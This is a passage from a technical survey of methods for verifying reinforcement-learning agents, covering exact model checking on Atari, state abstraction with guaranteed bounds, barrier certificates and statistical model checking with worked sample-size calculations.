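No preprint since 2021 appears to report another exact check of agents on the real Atari emulator. The later COOL-MC studies of real applications concern medicine and bridge maintenance, and the 2024 extension of COOL-MC again used simplified PRISM versions of Atari games.

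In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) reused safety labels from the 2021 study, but they describe exact PCTL verification as "much too big for Atari games". Their shield instead learns a model of the game and estimates risk from sampled runs of that model, so it doesn't need to rewind the emulator and they could use it during training.

Goodall and Belardinelli also point out that a short look-ahead can lead an agent into a trap. In their example, a robot moves on a grid with a conveyor belt that ends in acid. If the robot looks only two cells ahead, it steps onto the belt before it sees the acid, and then it can't get off. Their shield therefore adds a second network, which estimates the danger beyond the look-ahead. In a later paper, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they report better results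 than other safety-aware methods on a set of Atari games. Neither paper provides an exact result for the real game, because the learned model may be wrong.

The agents in the 2021 study use older algorithms, published between about 2013 and 2018. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, mentions a 2020 agent that succeeded in 57 Atari games, but the study did not include it. The study's code is public, but nobody seems to have tested newer agents on all 43 properties, so it is unknown whether they would still violate 24 of them.

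There is some indirect evidence that newer training runs haven't solved the problem. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PPO on rewritten versions of 15 Atari games, then changed the games slightly. The agents usually did worse, even when the change made the game easier. This tested robustness rather than safety, and PPO is a standard method rather than the strongest one. Still, it suggests that an exact result for one version of a game might not hold for a slightly different one.

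### Would a faster emulator help?

Atari games now run much faster than they did on the original console, but the published speeds use different units.

| Program | Reported speed | Runs the original games? |
|---|---|---|
| CuLE | 155 million frames per hour, or about 43,000 per second | yes |
| EnvPool | up to 280,000 steps per second | yes |
| ALE-VectorEnv | up to 360,000 steps per second | yes |
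| JAXtari (Delfosse and colleagues) | at least 1 million steps per second | no |
| jaxtari (Maier and colleagues) | 3.1 million processor instructions per second | yes |

The figures for EnvPool, ALE-VectorEnv and JAXtari come from Delfosse and colleagues, who ran EnvPool and ALE-VectorEnv on a machine with 128 processor cores and their own program, JAXtari, on one graphics card. *Octax* (2025) gives EnvPool's speed as up to a million frames per second. The two figures for EnvPool are compatible if each step covers four frames.

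For the program in the last row, Maier and colleagues report 3 million "environment steps" per second, but their appendix defines a step as one instruction of the console's processor rather than a frame. A frame takes tens of thousands of processor cycles, and each instruction takes several, so the program probably runs at around a thousand frames per second in total across about 4,000 parallel games. This is far slower than the other programs.

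In exchange, the emulator is very accurate. Maier and colleagues found that its memory and screen matched Xitari's exactly in all 64 games they tested, but each comparison covered at most 60 frames.

Delfosse and colleagues' JAXtari, an unrelated program with almost the same name, runs rewritten versions of more than 45 Atari games instead of the originals. Its developers warn that details such as timing and collisions may differ, and that agents generally can't move from one simulator to another without retraining. A check in JAXtari would therefore apply to the rewritten game, much as COOL-MC's result applies to its PRISM model, although the rewritten games are far closer to the originals than the PRISM model is.

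Speed was not a serious obstacle to the deterministic check. If one run can serve all the properties of a game, the 2021 study needs at most 31 × 7 × 540,000 ≈ 117 million frames. At CuLE's reported speed, generating these would take about 45 minutes, not counting the time to run the networks.

With sticky actions, a faster emulator hardly helps exhaustive checking. If every frame branched and no histories merged, an emulator running a million steps per second would take about 36 minutes to go through all histories of 30 frames and 25 days for 40 frames. An emulator a thousand times faster could cover only ten more frames in the same time, or a sixth of a second of play.

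The check can succeed only if many histories lead to the same state, and a builder must store the states it has seen to recognise repeats. If the agent observes four frames, each state must include the memory contents for all four, which take at least 512 bytes. At a million new states per second, 16 GB would fill in about half a minute. The remaining bottleneck is therefore the number of distinct states rather than emulator speed. A useful first experiment would be to count these states frame by frame for a simple game such as Freeway and see how far the count stays below 2^k.

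Checking an agent also requires running its network. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour, so the game, the network and the learning together ran at 28,000 steps per second or more. At that speed, checking every run in which a single action is repeated by mistake would take about three hours. A five-minute game has about 4,500 decisions, so each of the 30 starts would need 4,500 extra runs, for a total of about 300 million steps. This would show whether one repeated action is enough to make a safe agent unsafe, but it would not give the probability of a violation under sticky actions, which repeat far more than one action per game.

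## Merging states and keeping a guaranteed bound

When an agent can reach too many states to store, a model checker can work on an abstraction, a smaller model in which one state stands for many of the original ones. A correctly built abstraction gives a sound bound on the probability of an accident, meaning a limit that the true probability cannot cross, but it rarely gives the exact probability.

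### Why a smaller model can be enough

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a hall. It ends up on dry floor with probability 0.7 and on damp floor with probability 0.3. It falls with probability 0.02 on dry floor and 0.10 on damp floor, so its exact probability of falling is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.044.

If we merge the dry and damp floor into one state, that state has no single probability of falling, so the model offers two actions there, one that behaves like dry floor and one that behaves like damp floor. This makes the model an MDP, and `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` give 0.02 and 0.10. The true probability must lie between them, because the robot's real behavior is one way of choosing between the actions. The interval proves that the robot falls with probability at most 0.1, but not whether that probability is within a limit of 0.05.

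If both kinds of floor had the same probability of falling, the interval would shrink to a single number and the merge would lose no precision. The more the merged states differ, the wider the interval gets. If the merged state also included a patch of ice where the robot would fall with probability 0.9, the interval would become 0.02 to 0.90. It would widen even if the robot never stepped on the ice, because the merged state doesn't distinguish between parts of the floor.

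Repeated visits to a merged state also widen the interval, because the model allows the worst choice every time. Over ten crossings, the true probability of at least one fall is 0.36, while merging the dry and damp floor states gives an interval of 0.18 to 0.65.

For the upper limit to be valid, a merged state has to be labelled unsafe if any of its original states is unsafe. Merging "fallen" with the floor would therefore give an upper limit of 1. The same rule can push the lower limit above the true value, because safe states now count as failures, which is why several of the methods below give only an upper limit. If the bound is too loose, it is usually refined by splitting some merged states and checking again.

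### Lumping fuel levels in COOL-MC

COOL-MC's version of this idea, feature abstraction, blurs what the policy observes. Write a state as (q, i), where i is one feature, such as the fuel level, and q is everything else. The user divides the values of i into groups. Gross and colleagues then replace the policy π with a permissive policy τ, which allows every action that π would choose for some value in the same group:

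τ(q, i) = { π(q, k) : k is in the same group as i }

If the policy takes different actions in states that are merged, the merged state allows all of those actions, so the result is an MDP instead of a Markov chain. Storm computes the best and worst values over these choices. The original policy always picks one of the allowed actions, so its value lies between the two.

The taxi on the four-cell road shows the effect. Under a more cautious policy, it parks at the rank after the first job if it has two units of fuel or less. The probability of being stranded is then 0.1225, compared with 0.2639 for the simple policy. The cautious policy picks up the second passenger at fuel level 3 and parks at level 2, so if these levels are lumped, the permissive policy allows both actions at both levels. The probability of being stranded then lies between 0.0361, if the taxi always parks, and 0.2341, if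 it always sets off. Lumping levels 1 to 4 widens the range to 0.0083–0.2639, and the upper limit is no better than the simple policy's result.

Gross and colleagues grouped the top fuel levels of their larger taxi model, for instance 8, 9 and 10, to represent a car without an exact fuel sensor. The interval between the best and worst cases covers such a car whatever its gauge error, as long as the reading stays within the right group. They varied the level at which the group starts, and the best and worst cases moved closer together as that level rose. This makes sense, because a group that starts at 9 contains only two levels.

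Feature abstraction works with any network, but it does not save memory. Each state still contains the exact fuel level, and allowing more actions can only add reachable states. In the worst case, the resulting model is as large as the full MDP. The method is therefore more useful for studying poor sensors than for addressing state explosion.

COOL-MC's feature remapping looks similar, but it changes the feature's value before the network receives it, so τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i)) for some mapping μ. For example, Gross and colleagues made the network receive level 6 whenever the true level was between 6 and 10. Every state still has one action, so the check is exact, but only for the altered policy. If the cautious taxi reads level 2 as 3, its probability of being stranded is 0.2341, and if it reads 3 as 2, the probability is 0.0361. Neither number is a bound on the original policy, and someone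 who computed only one could not tell whether the original policy was safer or more dangerous than the altered one.

### Bounding a network's choice over a whole region

In many control tasks, the state consists of real numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pole. There are infinitely many states, so some must be merged. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) merges them into boxes, which give each variable a lower and an upper limit. The difficulty is determining which action the network chooses everywhere in a box, since querying it at a few points proves nothing about the rest.

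They add a final layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses action a and positive where it doesn't. Then they compute limits on this output for the whole box. If the upper limit is below 0, the network always chooses a in the box. If the lower limit is above 0, it never does. Otherwise they cut the box in half and check each half.

A network with one hidden neuron is enough to show the steps. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, the neuron computes h = max(0, 2x − 1), and the output is h − 0.4.

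| Region of x | Limits on h | Limits on the output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 0.6 | undecided, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | always chooses a |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 0.6 | undecided, split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 | undecided, split |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.6 | never chooses a |

The splitting closes in on x = 0.7, where the choice changes, and stops at a chosen precision.

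With more neurons, simple intervals become too wide because they ignore how the neurons are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Bacci and Parker therefore also use linear constraints on each neuron. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u, its output y must satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These constraints form a triangle around the true curve, so the computed limits are valid but not exact.

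Once the action is known for a box, the equations of motion give a new box that contains every possible next state. In this study, randomness comes from faulty controls, which execute an action twice with probability 0.2, so each box leads to two others, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. PRISM computes the highest probability of reaching a failure box within a fixed number of steps, and Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability can't be higher. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are known and that the motion is deterministic apart from the faults.

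The experiments used a pendulum with two variables and a cart-pole system (a pole balanced on a cart) with four. Both networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The pendulum needed about 160,000 boxes at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the cart-pole needed up to 75,000. On a machine with 64 GB of memory, the pendulum run took about 50 minutes and the cart-pole run about 30.

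All of this covered only seven steps, or about a seventh of a second of balancing at the usual 0.02 seconds per step. From one exact starting state, seven steps with two outcomes each would produce at most 255 states, which COOL-MC's approach could handle easily. The boxes are necessary because the result covers a range of starting states. For the pendulum, the method found large areas of starting angles and speeds where the failure probability is exactly 0 over those seven steps.

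### Shapes that keep the distance between two cars

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) removes the time limit but does not compute probabilities. Its method tries to prove that the agent never reaches a bad state. It computes the regions reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until a new region lies entirely inside the earlier ones. Later steps then cannot reach any new states, so if none of the regions contains a bad state, the agent is safe forever.

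To find the next region, the method encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, with an extra 0-or-1 variable for each hidden neuron that records whether the neuron is switched on. A solver can then find the furthest point of the region in any given direction. With two layers of 64 neurons there are 2^128 on/off combinations, so the method depends on the solver ruling out most of them early.

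Boxes often fail here. Suppose an agent keeps its car exactly 20 metres behind the car in front, which is somewhere between 40 and 70 metres along the road. The agent's car is then between 20 and 50 metres along. A box contains every combination of positions in these two ranges, including a crash that can't happen, with the agent's car at 50 metres and the front car at 40.

Octagons also limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables, so they preserve the distance between the cars. But both cars keep moving along the road, so each octagon lies further along than the last and the search never ends. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker solved this with a hand-made shape that limits the distance and the difference in speed, but not the cars' positions on the road.

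With a limit of 300 seconds per agent, they proved safety for all 11 agents that keep a ball bouncing and for 20 of 22 car agents. For the cart-pole, they proved safety for three of six agents with a time step of 0.02 seconds and four of six with a time step of 0.001 seconds. The proofs at the shorter step needed only 18 regions on average. The largest networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

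When the car agents' observations could be wrong by up to 0.05, the number proved safe fell from 20 to 5. The paper interprets this as a loss of safety. But the method can't prove that an agent is unsafe, because a region may include a bad state that the agent never reaches, so some of the other 17 agents may be safe. The main practical drawback is that someone has to design a suitable shape for the regions in each system. For the cart-pole, neither boxes nor octagons over all the variables worked for any agent.

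### When the policy itself is random

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, returned to probabilities and to time limits, this time for networks that draw their actions at random. Over a region, the probability of each action is now a range. Suppose that a network's raw scores are between 1 and 2 for braking and between 0 and 1 for accelerating. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. Braking is most likely when its score is 2 and the other is 0, which gives e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and least likely when both scores are 1, which gives 0.5. (The paper's formula for the upper limit uses 1 minus the other action's lowest score instead of the score itself. This would give 0.73, below a value that the network might reach, so it is presumably a misprint.)

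The method splits a region until the probability range for each action is narrower than a threshold. This produces an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities, and a version of PRISM computes the worst case. To save time, the method can also reuse an old region whenever a new one lies inside it. The rows below show how much these choices matter for the bouncing ball, using the same set of starting states and 20 steps throughout.

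| Shape | Reuses old regions | Abstract states | Upper limit on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Octagons | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 min |
| Boxes | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Octagons | no | 16,837 | 0 | 111 min |

The octagons prove that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, so the 0.63 in the first row is entirely due to the merging. An engineer who saw only that row could easily conclude that the agent was dangerous.

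Loosening the threshold has a similar effect. In the car task, with boxes and reuse, raising it from 0.33 to 0.5 cut the time from 85 to 29 minutes but raised the upper limit from 0.084 to 0.62. More flexible shapes did not always help. When Bacci and Parker chose the shapes' directions by sampling the network's behavior, the limit with reuse at the 0.33 threshold was 0.47, compared with 0.084 for boxes.

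The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Within three hours, the method reached 20 steps for the ball, seven for the cars and six for an inverted pendulum. Most of the time went into building the regions rather than solving the model.

### Splitting regions and retraining

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into boxes and, from the start of training, gives the network the lower and upper limits of the current box instead of the exact state. A task with two variables therefore needs four inputs. Every state in a box gets the same action, so bounding the network over a box is trivial.

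After a round of training, Trainify builds a graph of the boxes. For each box, it looks up the action and computes the smallest box that contains all possible next states. Every box in the graph that overlaps this new box counts as a successor. A model checker then tests the graph against properties that must hold on every run, such as "the car eventually reaches the hilltop". The graph has no probabilities, and the method assumes the motion is known and deterministic.

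In the paper's example, a car in a valley has a position p between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity v between 0 and 0.02, and the network pushes it to the right with a force of 0.001. Its next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p), which ranges from about −0.0015 to 0.0189. The paper gives −0.0035 to 0.0165, which leaves out the highest velocities. This is probably a slip in the example, but a tool with the same error would miss states the car can reach, so its proofs would be invalid.

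When the boxes are computed correctly, the graph contains every real run and usually some impossible ones. A property that holds on every run in the graph therefore also holds for the agent, but a violation may come from an impossible run. Without checking whether it does, Trainify splits the boxes where the property failed, retrains the network on the finer boxes, and repeats this until every property holds. This is counterexample-guided refinement with retraining added. Trainify splits only the variables that the property mentions, because halving all n variables would turn one box into 2ⁿ.

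Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control tasks, with 16 combinations of network and property, and it proved the property in all 16. They also trained ordinary agents on the same tasks and checked them with Verisig 2.0, which analyses the network directly. Verisig proved the property in eight of the 16 cases, left two undecided and did not support the other six. Simulations found real violations in three of the eight unproved cases. The comparison favors Trainify because its networks were built to be easy to check, but its agents earned about as much reward as the ordinary ones.

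The size of the network hardly affects Trainify's checking time. For the car in the valley, going from two layers of 16 neurons to two layers of 200 raised Trainify's time from 27 to 29 seconds and Verisig's from 46 to 3,709 seconds. The largest network had three layers of 200 neurons and controlled a cart with a rotating arm, a system with four variables. The cart-pole took the longest to check, at 3,266 seconds. In both tasks, the proof covers only a fixed number of steps.

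Trainify's main weakness is that impossible runs can trigger repeated splitting and retraining, and the soundness theorem does not guarantee that this will end. Trainify also can't check an agent already trained in the ordinary way.

Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, start from an ordinary trained network instead. They divide the state space into small cells, query the network at five random points in each cell, and assign the most common action to the whole cell. If fewer than four of the five points agree, they sample again. For continuous actions, they take the average. The resulting proof applies to the extracted policy. As with feature remapping, it does not carry over to the original network, which may act differently in part of a cell.

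As with COOL-MC's chains, the number of variables is a poor predictor of how many states an agent reaches. Four cars driving in a line have seven variables, but the agent reached only 9,721 cells, and the check took 154 seconds. The car in the valley has two variables and needed 1.2 million cells, because the cells were only 0.0001 wide. For the cart with the rotating arm, the search stopped at its limit of a million cells, so the proof covers only 24 steps.

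One property of a pendulum failed verification only because merging states had added impossible paths. Such overestimation is the major obstacle in this field, according to *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, a later paper by Tian, Zhi and colleagues, several of whom helped develop Trainify.

### Learning the smaller model from data

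All the methods so far need a model of the environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez remove this requirement in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021). They learn a small discrete model from recorded steps, together with a simpler copy of the policy that works on the small model. A neural network, the encoder, assigns each real state to one of a finite number of codes, which are the states of the small model.

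A recorded step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. Let z and z′ be the codes of s and s′. Leaving out some details, training maximises

log P(s′ | z′) + log P(r | z, a) + log π̄(a | z) − KL( φ(· | s′) ‖ P̄(· | z) )

The first term favours codes from which the real state can be reconstructed. The second and third favour accurate predictions of the reward and of the original agent's action, where π̄ is the copied policy. The last term compares the code that the encoder φ gives the next state with the code that the small model P̄ predicted. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Results from model checking the small model apply to the real environment only if this difference stays small.

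If, at every step, the small model's probability that the next code falls in any given set is off by at most ε, the errors add up to at most kε over k steps. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, a computed accident probability of 0.02 proves only that the true probability is at most 0.12. The encoding must also preserve the labels, so a state with a collision must not share a code with a safe one.

In practice, ε has to be estimated from samples. Bacci and Parker call the resulting guarantee "probably approximately correct", meaning it holds up to a stated error and with a stated confidence. This is weaker than the bounds above, which hold with certainty if the model is right. The guarantee also applies to the copied policy rather than the original network.

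The estimate is an average over the data, so it can hide a large error where the agent rarely went. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learned mostly in the main corridor. The model predicts that a shortcut is safe, but the data contain no forklifts there. If one step in 10,000 was in the shortcut, a completely wrong prediction there adds only 0.0001 to the average error. The old guarantee would be worthless if the agent later started to use the shortcut regularly.

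Delgrange writes that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. He proposes updating them while the agent runs, so that a verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it is not yet clear how well this would work.

### Certificates that replace the list of states

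A certificate proves a property with a function instead of a list of reachable states. For a safety property, this can be a function B that gives each state a non-negative number. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its average value after a step must never be higher than its value before the step. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B(initial state).

On the walkway from the first section, B can be 0.06 at start, 0.6 at the edge, 0 at the goal and 1 for fallen. From start, the average of B after one step is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which is no higher than B at start. From the edge, it is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.53, which is below 0.6. The other two states lead only to themselves, so B stays the same there. A robot at start therefore falls with probability at most 0.06, and the exact value is 0.0526. The proof checks each state once, without solving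 any equations. If B is a formula, one argument can cover infinitely many states.

The hard part is finding B. Recent work trains a second neural network, usually as a barrier function, which separates safe from unsafe states, or as a Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles down. This approach then requires a proof that the trained function satisfies its conditions everywhere in the relevant region, which again means bounding a network over a region. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

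Their survey describes two probabilistic developments from 2025. One is a certificate that holds with high confidence instead of certainty and monitors the agent while it runs. The other bounds the probability that a network chooses an unsafe action within a region of uncertain inputs. It does not assume a particular kind of noise, but it examines only one decision at a time. Delgrange is more sceptical about certificates for open environments. He points out that methods that build safety into training need either an accurate model of the dangers or fully known, differentiable equations of motion, or else do not scale to large tasks.

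### Image input

The agents in the box, polyhedron and refinement studies above observed at most seven physical quantities, the number for the four cars. In Marzari and colleagues' comparison of tools, convolutional networks, the usual type for images, appear only among tools that check a single decision rather than a whole run.

Boxes work poorly for images. A box around an Atari screen has 33,600 dimensions, one for each pixel, and most of the points inside it are not screens the game could produce. There is also no simple equation for computing the next image from the current one, as there is for a pendulum's angle. Jin and colleagues say their boxes suit systems with few variables, and they leave larger systems to future work.

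A learned encoder is probably the most natural way around this, because it can turn an image into a code before checking starts. But the guarantee would then depend on sampled data. The only image-based examples described so far that check whole runs and give an exact probability are COOL-MC's James Bond and Crazy Climber benchmarks, whose images have just a few pixels.

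## Sampling episodes when the states cannot be listed

Statistical model checking runs the agent many times and counts the episodes in which a property holds. It needs only a simulator and a rule for deciding from an episode's record whether the property held. Because it doesn't need a list of states, it also works for agents with image input, continuous variables or memory. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that the method uses constant memory regardless of model size and easily handles models with billions of states.

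### How many episodes are enough

Let p be the true probability of a failure and p̂ the fraction of failures in n independent episodes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is off by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For this chance to be at most δ, the right-hand side must be at most δ. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444.4, so 18,445 episodes are enough. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the same number of episodes is enough for the walkway with four states and the 12 × 12 collision task with three million.

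| Error | Episodes at 95% confidence | Episodes at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,521 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 1.84 million | 3.80 million |

Higher confidence is cheap, but each extra decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many episodes.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes this bound as inefficient for probabilities and recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval. The interval's upper limit is the failure probability at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur with probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the failure probability at which that number or more would occur with probability δ/2. For an error of 0.01, the interval requires about 9,700 episodes in the worst case, when p is one half.

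Many tools use the textbook normal interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which reaches its stated confidence level only on average over all values of the failure probability p. It is least reliable when failures are rare. If an agent fails in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no failure 37% of the time. The interval is then 0 to 0, which excludes the true value, so the "95%" interval is wrong at least 37% of the time.

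Budde and colleagues note that stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough is also unsound, because the interval's width is correlated with the estimate. Fixing the number of episodes in advance is safer.

### What a clean run supports

Suppose that all n episodes are free of failures. If the failure probability were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. With 95% confidence, n clean episodes therefore support a failure probability below about 3/n. (A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval would give 3.7/n, because it reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.)

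Showing that fewer than one episode in a million fails takes about three million episodes without a failure. If one failure occurs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 4.7/n, where n is the number of episodes, and the same claim needs 4.7 million episodes. An engineer who keeps adding episodes after each failure until the limit is low enough gets several chances to pass, which lowers the real confidence.

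The agent also has to be much safer than the claim requires to be likely to pass. An agent that fails once in two million episodes satisfies the limit but has only a 22% chance of completing three million episodes without a failure. For a 95% chance, it must fail less than once in 58 million episodes.

Exact checking doesn't have this difficulty, as the one-in-a-million result in Gross's bridge study showed.

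### How the result differs from an exact one

An exact check gives the probability within the model, up to the solver's tolerance and rounding. Statistical model checking gives an interval, using a method whose intervals miss the true probability in at most, say, 5% of uses. Nobody can tell from the interval alone whether it is one of the misses. A finite number of episodes also cannot prove that a failure is impossible, whereas an exact check can, by showing that no failure state is reachable.

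The stated confidence applies to one property at a time. The same episodes can be used to check several properties, but at least one of five 95% intervals could be wrong up to 25% of the time. D'Argenio and colleagues divide the permitted error among the intervals (the Bonferroni correction). Keeping 95% confidence across five properties then requires 99% for each, which raises the number of episodes from 18,445 to 26,492.

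To estimate the probability of ever crashing, a simulator has to end every episode, so it must detect when a crash can no longer happen. Budde and colleagues point out that this can, in general, require storing as many states as the model has, which removes the memory advantage of sampling. If the simulator cuts episodes off instead, the user can count the unfinished ones as crashes when computing an upper limit on the crash probability, and as safe when computing a lower limit.

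Nested formulas are also awkward to check by sampling. The taxi's passenger requirement, for example, would need a new batch of episodes from every state where a passenger is on board.

However, sampling tests the simulator itself instead of a handwritten model of it. In the taxi example, the model had too few traffic jams, and the exact result computed from it was off by 0.078. Sampling 18,445 episodes from the simulator would have given an estimate within 0.01 of the right value, with 95% confidence. Neither method corrects for differences between the simulator and the real world.

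### From formal models to any Gymnasium environment

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) first applied the idea to trained neural networks. In each state, the simulator uses the network to choose an action, then draws the next state from an MDP's transition probabilities, until the episode ends. The test case was Racetrack, where a vehicle must reach a goal line on a grid without hitting a wall, and each attempt to accelerate or brake may fail.

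An extended version, *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022), used heat maps to show the starting positions from which a network was unsafe. Some networks were very unsafe even though the usual measures of learning did not show it. Because the environment was an MDP, the paper could also compare a network with the best possible policy on models of moderate size. But the method required a formal, executable model written in JANI, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes.

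PyDSMC, released in 2025, removes that requirement. The user supplies a trained agent, a Gymnasium environment and a Python function that evaluates the property on a recorded episode. If the user sets a permitted error, PyDSMC samples until the confidence interval is narrow enough. If the user instead limits the time or number of episodes, it reports the interval obtained within that limit. By default, it aims for 95% confidence and an error of 5% of the estimated value. Because this error is relative, rare failures require many episodes, about 1.5 million at a failure probability of 0.001.

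PyDSMC chooses the statistical method automatically, but by default it uses the standard, unsound ones. Users who ask for sound methods get the following:

| Quantity | Fixed number of episodes | Fixed absolute error | Fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Clopper-Pearson | Clopper-Pearson, with n computed in advance | EBStop |
| Value with known limits | DKW | Hoeffding, with n computed in advance | EBStop |
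| Value without known limits | none | none | none |

EBStop uses the variance observed so far to determine after each episode whether to continue, and it remains sound. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) method bounds the whole distribution of results and derives an interval for the average from that bound.

Gros and colleagues tested PyDSMC on eight environments, including the Atari game Breakout and four MuJoCo robots. Procgen, a set of randomly generated games, also has a compatible interface, but they did not test PyDSMC on it.

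In Breakout, the agent's average score over 10,000 episodes was 25.81, and the DKW interval was 24.84 to 37.54. With that many episodes, DKW allows for 1.36% of the probability being somewhere other than where the sample put it. The interval is wide because the upper limit is calculated as if those 1.36% of games all reached the maximum score of 864, which would raise the average by 11.7.

These episodes took 10 hours and 38 minutes on a machine with 24 processor cores. At that speed, the three million episodes needed for a one-in-a-million claim would take about 133 days.

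In Minigrid, a grid with moving obstacles, the agent reached the goal in 49% of episodes and mostly failed by standing still until time ran out. The reported collision probability was 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. PyDSMC treated this property as settled after 1,000 episodes. If it had stopped there without a collision, the true probability could still have been as high as 0.3%. The narrow intervals for other properties suggest that the run continued to about 249,000 episodes. If none of those had a collision, the upper limit is about 0.0012%. Either limit is more informative than the reported interval.

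For the simulated robot Half Cheetah, the normal-approximation confidence interval for the probability of a negative total reward was 0.0049 to 0.0131. Clopper-Pearson would give about 0.0053 to 0.0142 for the same data, so the normal approximation slightly understates the risk here.

EBStop's guarantee depends on a correct range for the total reward. For a driving task called PGTG, Gros and colleagues give this range as −100 to 150, but they report an average of 208.79, and the reward rules allow up to 250. If they ran EBStop with the narrower range, its guarantee does not hold for that result.

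They also found that the agent saved when training reward was highest was often a poor choice, because evaluation performance peaked at other points in training. A developer can sample episodes from every saved version and keep the best, but its score will be partly luck, so the final estimate should come from new episodes.

### Training until the agent passes

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) makes the statistical check part of training. Its program improves a policy with an evolution strategy, which changes the network's weights at random, measures the effect on reward and safety, and moves the weights in the better direction. Training starts with a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and any random disturbances. The program then tests the policy on new random scenarios. If the policy fails any of them, the program adds those to the training set and repeats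 the process. Once the policy passes every new scenario in a test, the program returns it with a certificate.

The certificate applies the clean-run argument at a stricter confidence level. It gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a safety violation or to less than a stated reward within a fixed number of steps. This requires 459 consecutive successes, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.01. Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 for each certificate. The extra successes help because the program may test many policies before one passes, and the paper describes no correction for this. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios has a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so even with a hundred attempts, the chance of certifying such a policy by luck would be less than 0.5%.

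The certified reward for the simulated Humanoid was 12,240, higher than the published average for any of the ten methods compared. For the four-legged Ant it was 6,505, below the best published average of 10,133. Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 ready-made policies from a public collection for safety alone. Only six passed, and none of the four Humanoid policies did.

According to the paper's introduction, its Humanoid never falls from any initial state. The certificate is weaker because it does not rule out a fall in one start out of a hundred. Training the Humanoid took about 10,900 hours of processor time, spread over up to 1,000 cores, while the conventional methods took about 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card.

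### Agents with a memory

Recurrent networks are a problem for COOL-MC, but ordinary sampling handles them as easily as any other network because the simulator runs the network and keeps its memory from one step to the next. Sampling still estimates the probability that an episode fails.

A recurrent agent can reach the same state with different memories, depending on what happened before. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a method that fixes a state and estimates the share of possible memories that would make the agent choose a bad action there.

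Most random memory settings could never arise in practice. RNN-ProVe therefore records the memories that occur in each state during training, and trains a classifier network to recognise plausible ones. It then draws random memories, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to a bad action. The sample sizes come from Hoeffding's inequality. The total error is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that rate, and the sampling error.

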